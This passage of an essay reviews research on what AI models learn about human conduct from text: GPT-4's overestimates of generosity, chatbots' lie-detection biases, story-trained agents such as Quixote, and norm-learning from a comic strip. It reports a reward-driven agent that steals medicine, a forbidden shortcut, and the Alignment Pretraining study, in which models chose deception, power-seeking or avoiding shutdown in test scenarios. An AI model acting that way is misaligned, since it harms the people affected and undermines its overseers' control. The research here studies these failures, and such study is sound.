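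In one experiment, people took as many one-dollar bills as they liked from an envelope of ten and left the rest for a stranger. GPT-4 predicted that 200 of 1,000 Americans would keep everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would split the money equally, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave it all. If the gifts within each group were spread evenly over the possible amounts, the average gift would be about $3.75.

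Across the 94 experiments with the standard game, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average. GPT-4 predicted 42.4% and overestimated giving in 74 of the experiments. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing did worse, often misinterpreting the task. For 41 experiments, the researchers could compare GPT-4's predictions with the full range of people's choices.

| Share given away | People | GPT-4's prediction |
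|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

GPT-4 underestimated selfishness, but it also underestimated equal sharing, the closest thing in this game to routine decency. Its largest overestimate was of the share of people who give everything to a stranger. Such people are rare and make good stories, so this could be a sign of reporting bias after all, like the high scores that earlier models gave to murder. American television is full of people who are kinder than duty requires, and someone who learned about generosity from it might overestimate how much players in this game give.

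Other versions of the game count against this explanation. In one, people could also take some of the other participant's money, and on average they took more than they gave. People might well talk about someone who took a stranger's money, yet GPT-4 predicted that people would give on average. In another version, people could transfer all of the money or none of it, and the researchers changed only the verb in the instructions. When the verb was "boost", 5% of people gave the money, but GPT-4 predicted 36.8%. When it was "steal", 29% declined to keep the money, but GPT-4 predicted 55%. GPT-4 correctly predicted that more people would be generous when the verb was "steal", but it greatly overestimated their generosity with both verbs.

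The overestimate remained when the researchers looked only at papers that had been online before 2021, which GPT-4's training text could have included, so access to the right answers doesn't seem to have helped. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (2025), a later version of the study, reports that GPT-4o also overestimated altruism. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, so these results may not hold for the latest models.

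In a newer experiment, reported in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten leading models play the dictator game themselves. Four were consistently more generous than people. The models also played the ultimatum game, in which the other player can refuse an offer and leave both with nothing. That makes small offers riskier, but only five of the ten models offered more than they had in the dictator game. These results show how models divide imaginary money. A generous model could still predict accurately that people will keep most of theirs.

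### Believing what people say

Models have also seemed too trusting when asked whether someone is lying. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises decades of research in which people, too, judged statements true more often than false. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with his truth-default theory, in which people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This usually works well because most people lie so little.

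Markowitz and Hancock (2024) gave lie-detection tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, report that these chatbots were about as accurate as people but judged almost every statement to be true, even when the prompt was meant to make them suspicious.

The chatbots leaned strongly towards "true" even when Markowitz and Hancock told them how many of the statements were lies. Judging nearly everything true isn't necessarily naive. Researchers usually include far more lies in their tests than people meet in daily life, so someone who relied on how often people lie in daily life would call most of the statements true and miss many of the lies. If the chatbots had been doing this, it would be good news about what models learn from text, but they would then have switched to the new figure when they were given it. They may instead have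 been reluctant to accuse anyone.

That reluctance is not universal. In a 2025 study that Markowitz and Levine summarise, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to judge people truthful when they gave opinions about their friends, but lying when they were questioned about cheating. Telling it to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. The model may have learned from text that people being interrogated usually have something to hide. Stories about interrogations would certainly teach that, but the researchers did not test what caused these judgements.

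Markowitz and Levine's own experiment used 700 statements, ranging from hotel reviews to court testimony, with equal numbers of truths and lies in each sample. They tested four models, including newer ones from Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each model judged every statement under seven theories of deception, sometimes with passages from the relevant research to consult and sometimes without. Across the 39,200 judgments, the models classified the statement as true 58.3% of the time and were correct 54.6% of the time.

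The theory in the prompt had a large effect on how often the models judged statements true. With truth-default theory, they judged 88.1% of statements true. With the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details anyone could check, they judged only 32.2% true. Their accuracy in telling lies from truths varied much less, from 50.9% to 58.8%.

It is therefore hard to say how honest these models judge people to be. Even the judgments made without research passages seem to have followed a prompt describing one of the theories, so their average of 59.7% "true" is not the models' default. The models changed their judgments because of a description of a theory, whereas a person who moved to a town full of swindlers might become more suspicious only after meeting some of them.

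### Where the optimism comes from

Capraro and colleagues suggest that an effort to make GPT-4 "politically correct" may have given it an over-optimistic view of altruism. After a chatbot has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, to make it more helpful and polite. If raters preferred kind remarks about human nature, the chatbot would learn to make them. Capraro and colleagues also mention the original training text as a possible cause, but they tested neither explanation.

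Later training could explain why the results changed direction. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which gave murder high scores, had no such training, while the chatbots that overestimated generosity did. However, the chatbots were also newer and much larger, and they answered questions about gifts of money instead of filling in a blank about "the person", so any of these differences could have affected the results.

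None of these studies ran the obvious test, which is to put the same questions about conduct to one model before and after its later training. Capraro and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, and Kauf and colleagues left out models with later training because they wanted to know what models learn from text alone. Markowitz and Levine varied the theory and the research passages, but not the model's stage of training.

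Another explanation is that most of a model's training text isn't fiction. Research papers, for example, report how often people share money or return wallets. Yet nonfiction has its own reporting bias. Newspapers have more reason to cover a plane crash than a safe landing, and the text in which "murdered" outnumbered "hugged" came from the web rather than a collection of novels. Nonfiction also includes gloomy opinions about strangers, like those in the Toronto survey. Training on varied text could make a model's answers less gloomy than training on thrillers would, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4's answers were too cheerful.

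A large model might also correct for reporting bias without being told to. The best evidence is the colour tests, in which larger versions of GPT-3 and PaLM matched people's judgments more closely and the text's proportions less closely. Liu and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so the improvement didn't depend on added politeness training. If the same thing happens with conduct, a large model would also correct for the ordinary decency that stories leave out.

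But a reader who corrected accurately would have predicted that people give away about 31% of the money, not 42%. GPT-4 might have overcorrected, like a reader in Averley who thinks tellers are ten times more selective than they are. For instance, it might have learned that people are generally kinder than stories suggest and applied this to the dictator game, even though published experiments already give the right figures there. Nobody has shown that models do this. Later training is the simpler explanation for the excess, though the other two may help explain why the models weren't too pessimistic.

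The results also provide little evidence about routine decency. Few people expect a stranger to hand over an envelope of cash, and people whose lies fool a model in an experiment have usually lied because a researcher asked them to or because they were in trouble. None of these studies measured a model's estimates of how often people pay for their shopping, pass a knife to someone who needs it or cover a shift as promised. A model could overestimate how much people give to strangers while underestimating how often they turn up on time.

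Researchers could test this by asking models to predict the results of experiments like those with the lost wallets. The experiments would have to be new, since the results of the old ones may be in a model's training data, and researchers should also ask people to make the same predictions. If a model and the people predicted equally low return rates, the model might have learned its pessimism from people's opinions rather than from the events in their stories.

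### Stories without much trouble

In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that models' stories were more uniformly positive than people's, with fewer setbacks and less tension. The models therefore did not simply reproduce the proportion of trouble in human stories.

The models could write about trouble. When Tian and colleagues included features such as turning points in their instructions, the stories became more suspenseful. The calm stories therefore seem to be what a model writes by default. Later training could again be responsible, since a company has good reason to discourage a chatbot from answering an ordinary request with gore. But like the tests of generosity, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

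A larger collection shows a similar pattern. In 2025, Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, fifty for each of 236 countries and territories. In most of them, someone who lives in a small town, or has just returned to one, resolves a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. The stories still contain the breach and repair that Bruner described, but the breach is often no more serious than a lapsed festival.

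Someone who learned about human behaviour from these stories would probably think that people are kind and like festivals. That reader might learn little more about routine decency than a reader of crime novels does, because organising a festival is more than people expect of each other. A story without villains can still leave out ordinary conduct, such as customers paying for what they buy. Kamath and colleagues found that captions written by models leave out much of what people's captions leave out. The same could be true of stories, but neither Tian and colleagues nor Rettberg and Wigers counted how often characters paid for their meals.

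## Agents taught good conduct from stories

Some researchers have used stories to teach machines how to act. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) suggested that a machine able to understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values. Programmers can't list every way a machine might harm people, so they wanted their system, Quixote, to learn acceptable behaviour from examples.

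One experiment used a trip to the pharmacy. A program that earns points only for bringing medicine home will tend to steal it, because stealing takes the fewest steps. The program was meant to see a doctor, withdraw money from the bank and pay, as customers ordinarily do without anyone remarking on it.

### The errand

*Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes the simulated town, Pharmacy World, which has a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The agent, the program that acts in this town, can get what it needs by dealing with people such as the bank teller, or it can simply take it. Strong drugs require money and a prescription, while weak ones require only money. The researchers included the weak drugs so that an agent without a prescription could still finish the errand without stealing. The agent therefore always has an honest way to finish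 the errand, which isn't true of every real customer.

The agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. The researchers use stories to set the points:

1. Collect accounts of the errand and group sentences that describe the same event, such as "he paid" and "she handed over the money". Discard sentences that fit no group.
2. Build a graph of the events. It records which must come before others, which can't occur in the same story and which are optional.
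3. Turn the graph into a tree, with a branch for every story it allows. The agent's place in the tree records what it has done so far, so it can't keep earning points by walking in and out of the bank.
4. Give the agent points each time it reaches the next event in one of the stories.

The number of points depends on how many of the stories include the event:

*points for an event = 10 × share of stories that include it*

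Anything else the agent does costs it one point, which encourages it to be quick.

The pharmacy graph allowed 213 stories, and the agent practised the errand 200,000 times. Each medical examination had a one-in-four chance of failing to produce a prescription. The table shows what the trained agent did in each case, and how likely each case is if the two examinations fail independently.

| Examinations | Chance | What the agent did |
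|---|---|---|
| First succeeds | 75% | Went to the clinic, bank and pharmacy, and bought the strong drugs |
| First fails, second succeeds | about 19% | Went to the clinic, bank, doctor and pharmacy, and bought the strong drugs |
| Both fail | about 6% | Took the same route and bought the weak drugs |

The story-trained agent didn't steal in any of these cases. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, then asked 83 people to watch pairs of agents and say which acted more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent that earned points only for bringing drugs home, viewers chose the story-trained agent 74 times and the other agent 20 times, and called 14 a tie. They may have preferred the story-trained agent partly because they expect a human customer to pay.

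The story-trained agent did worse against an agent that copied how three human players had done the errand. Viewers chose the copying agent 42 times out of 91 and the story-trained agent only 14 times. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, whereas the story-trained agent went to the bank between examinations because that was more efficient. But the viewers' answers were noisy. When the first examination succeeded, the two agents behaved identically, yet 12 of 33 viewers thought one of them was more human.

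### Who would tell such a story?

Few people would volunteer a story about picking up a prescription and paying for it. Harrison and Riedl generated all 213 stories for Pharmacy World from a graph they drew by hand, without collecting any from people.

The method was meant for accounts that online workers write on request. An earlier program, Scheherazade, built graphs of events from such accounts. Its contributors are told to put only one event and one verb in each sentence, according to DARPA, the American military's research agency. Early results suggested that about forty accounts could be enough for one situation.

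These instructions produce something close to a script. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl gave the example of John, who walks to the bank and stands in line for the teller. He said that people who tell stories this simple tend to describe what should happen, so their characters queue, are polite and don't steal. Bower's students kept to the routine when asked for a list but often strayed from it when asked for a boring story, so the strict instructions probably matter as much as the topic.

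Harrison told WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that stories are "plentiful" and ideal for teaching socially acceptable behaviour. But accounts of John waiting for the teller are scarce unless somebody asks for them. Riedl conceded that real novels and films were still too complicated for artificial intelligence to understand. Language models have since become much better at following a plot, but even a program that understood every novel in a library would find few in which somebody fetches a prescription and nothing else happens.

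Harrison and Riedl (2016) did use stories from online workers in a later paper, also called *Learning From Stories*, and set them in a simulated bank robbery.

Georgia Tech's 2016 press release on Quixote discussed how robots could learn ethical behaviour without a "user manual" for being human. Plain accounts of everyday errands, such as trips to the bank, come close to being such a manual, but someone would have to commission many of them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* reported that Quixote worked best on tasks very similar to its stories. An agent that had learned to buy medicine might therefore need new accounts before it could return a library book or split a restaurant bill.

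Quixote is also especially vulnerable to omissions because it treats how often people mention an event as a measure of its importance. If paying appears in every account, it earns the agent 10 points. If it appears in only one account in twenty, it earns half a point, which is less than the penalty for taking a single step. Combining accounts helps when people leave out different events, but not when they all leave out the same one because it is too obvious to mention.

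Harrison and colleagues removed one event at a time from the tree and retrained the agent each time. They were concerned about errors in matching stories to actions, not about tellability. The agent stole when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs. It behaved acceptably when any other event was missing.

Schank's story about the tasteless hamburger leaves out the same sort of step. Human readers assume that John paid, but Quixote's agent filled the gap with the quickest action available. *Story Shaping*, a later technique, rewards an agent for making its surroundings resemble those in an example story. If the agent has only one example, a single teller's omission could have the same effect.

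### Preferring not to steal

An agent that always pays may not have learned that it ought to. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz made a broader version of this objection to the idea that machines could work out human values by observing what people do. They argued that simple models of behaviour miss much of what norms involve, including what someone should have done instead, and they favoured a hybrid approach over relying on learned behaviour alone.

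None of the 213 stories in Pharmacy World, for example, includes a theft, so the agent has no story in which people condemn one. It loses one point for stealing, the same as for a step in the wrong direction, so the points don't distinguish wronging the pharmacist from wasting time. An agent that had learned a rule against stealing would have kept to it even after the researchers removed the reward for buying.

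A GreaterWrong post about the paper quotes Riedl as saying that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" and had not learned the rule "do not steal". He thought people were similar, since they don't usually think through the consequences of their actions.

This is plausible as a description of habit. Most of the pharmacist's customers probably never consider stealing their tablets, so they don't need to recall a rule against it. But habit can't explain what they do when the routine fails. A customer whose card doesn't work will usually leave the tablets on the counter, even if she has never had to do so before. She does this because she knows the tablets aren't hers, and Quixote's agent had no such knowledge.

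The tree answers part of the objection, because it lets the researchers reward acts only in the right order. They could also add an explicit rule against theft, or use stories that include the wrong act and identify it as wrong.

### Goofus and Gallant

Each instalment of *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, pairs a boy who behaves badly with one who behaves well. Gallant, for instance, studies before he watches television.

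In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) chose the strip because writers often assume that readers already know what is acceptable. Children may not know this yet because, like Emily, they are still learning the routine.

The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They used half the sentences to train programs to tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, then tested the programs on the rest. The best program, a version of the early language model BERT, got 90.8% right, compared with 61.4% for BERT without this training.

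Twenty people who did the same task got only 81.8% right. This doesn't show that BERT understood manners better than they did, because it had studied hundreds of examples of the strip's own judgments and the people may have been answering a different question. The researchers had them follow the same procedure as for labelling other stories, which asked people to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising. Behaviour can be bad without being surprising, as when a small boy grabs the last biscuit.

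The researchers then tried the program on *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and on summaries of science fiction from fan websites. *Plotto* has entries such as a man forging a friend's name to escape his debts. The summaries include some routine decency, such as two *Star Wars* heroes travelling back to report what has happened. The researchers kept only sentences on which the people labelling them largely agreed.

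The table compares BERT's accuracy with that of a program that always gives the more common answer. The column for that program can be calculated from the other scores in the paper.

| Source | Always the commoner answer | BERT trained on the strip | BERT with further training on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus and Gallant* | about 50% | 90.8% | – |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
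| Science fiction | about 63% | 65.0% | 87.4% |

On *Plotto*, the strip-trained BERT was no more accurate than a program that gave the same answer every time, although Frazier and colleagues present the transfer as a success. BERT had learned something, because it could identify some examples of both kinds of conduct. Another model did better on science fiction, with 73.1%. Still, the strip's lessons transferred much less well than BERT's accuracy suggests.

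A program also can't learn from the strip how common good conduct is, because the strip's format makes about half the acts good, however children actually behave. The balance was quite different in the other sources. If the paper's scores treat acceptable conduct as the "positive" class, as its labels for the strip do, about a quarter of the *Plotto* sentences and about five-eighths of those from science fiction were acceptable. Even these proportions don't fairly represent the sources, because the researchers had removed many entries.

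A program that is good at recognising misconduct can therefore still be wrong about most of the acts it flags when misconduct is rare. Suppose BERT were 90.8% accurate on both good and bad acts, and somebody used it to check all 10,000 dealings in Averley. It would flag about 182 of the 200 dishonest dealings, but also about 902 of the 9,800 honest ones, so five out of six flags would be false. The user would need to know how common dishonesty is in Averley to judge how far to trust a flag.

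*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) added 819 pictures to the collection. With a larger share of the sentences used for training, BERT's accuracy rose to 94%. A program that only classified sentences as positive or negative in tone got 62%, so pleasant words alone don't explain BERT's accuracy. On the smaller set of sentences with pictures, a program that used both words and pictures got 77%, compared with about 73% for the best program using only words and about 72% for the best using only pictures.

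The researchers also wanted to label the principle behind each act, such as "be responsible". They gave online workers 27 principles to choose from, but the workers agreed only moderately on which applied, so people may agree that Gallant was right but disagree about why. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose two principles for each act and asked people to check them. In a sample of 100 acts, the reviewers accepted at least one principle 93% of the time and both 61%. Approving a suggestion is easier than choosing from a list of 27, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o understood the acts better than the workers.

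Some acts don't fit the division into good and bad. In one strip, a boy apologises to his father and says he thinks he has broken the camera. Al Nahian and colleagues found that their program had difficulty with such cases because breaking a camera is bad but admitting it is good. The admission is routine decency, but the boy could only make it because something had gone wrong.

The collection is small, and Frazier and colleagues point out that its norms are American. Still, it shows that a program can learn to recognise acceptable conduct from stories whose writers intend to teach it, although most novelists don't write with that aim.

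### Changing the mix of text

Researchers can change what a language model learns by altering the proportions of different kinds of text in its training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about artificial intelligence in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on that text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well. Other language models wrote these documents in forms including news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries.

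The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with a choice of two actions. One of the two was misaligned, such as deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The invented documents covered scenarios like 2,671 of these situations, but none like the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

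| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the figures of 45% and 51% may reflect no preference more than a leaning towards bad behaviour. The documents about badly behaved AI also made no difference in situations they didn't cover. These results are weak evidence that stories about bad AI make models behave badly. The evidence for good examples is much stronger, because they cut misaligned choices to 9% and the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

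Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI, and it lowered the models' average score on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only during the last tenth of this training.

The effect persisted after the later training that chatbots get. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, a model might benefit from training on bad examples as well as good ones.

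These documents are all about AI characters, so they bear on ordinary human decency only by analogy. The conduct in them isn't routine either. A typical document describes a machine that could gain something by deceiving people in a high-stakes situation and explains why it chose not to. The machine resembles the customer who hesitated at the bus stop more than the customers who simply paid, so its story is tellable by Ryan's standard.

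The models mostly acted like the AI systems in the documents, so the repeated mentions of good behaviour didn't make it seem unusual, although Susan's remark about John had that effect.

The analogy fails in one important way. A model that learns from invented documents that AI assistants are honest, and then behaves honestly, helps make those documents true, but documents about honest shoppers would not make shoppers more honest. A model trained on millions of such documents might predict that almost everyone pays, but its estimate would depend on how many the writers produced. To make the estimate accurate, the writers would need to know how often people really pay, and they could give the model that figure directly.
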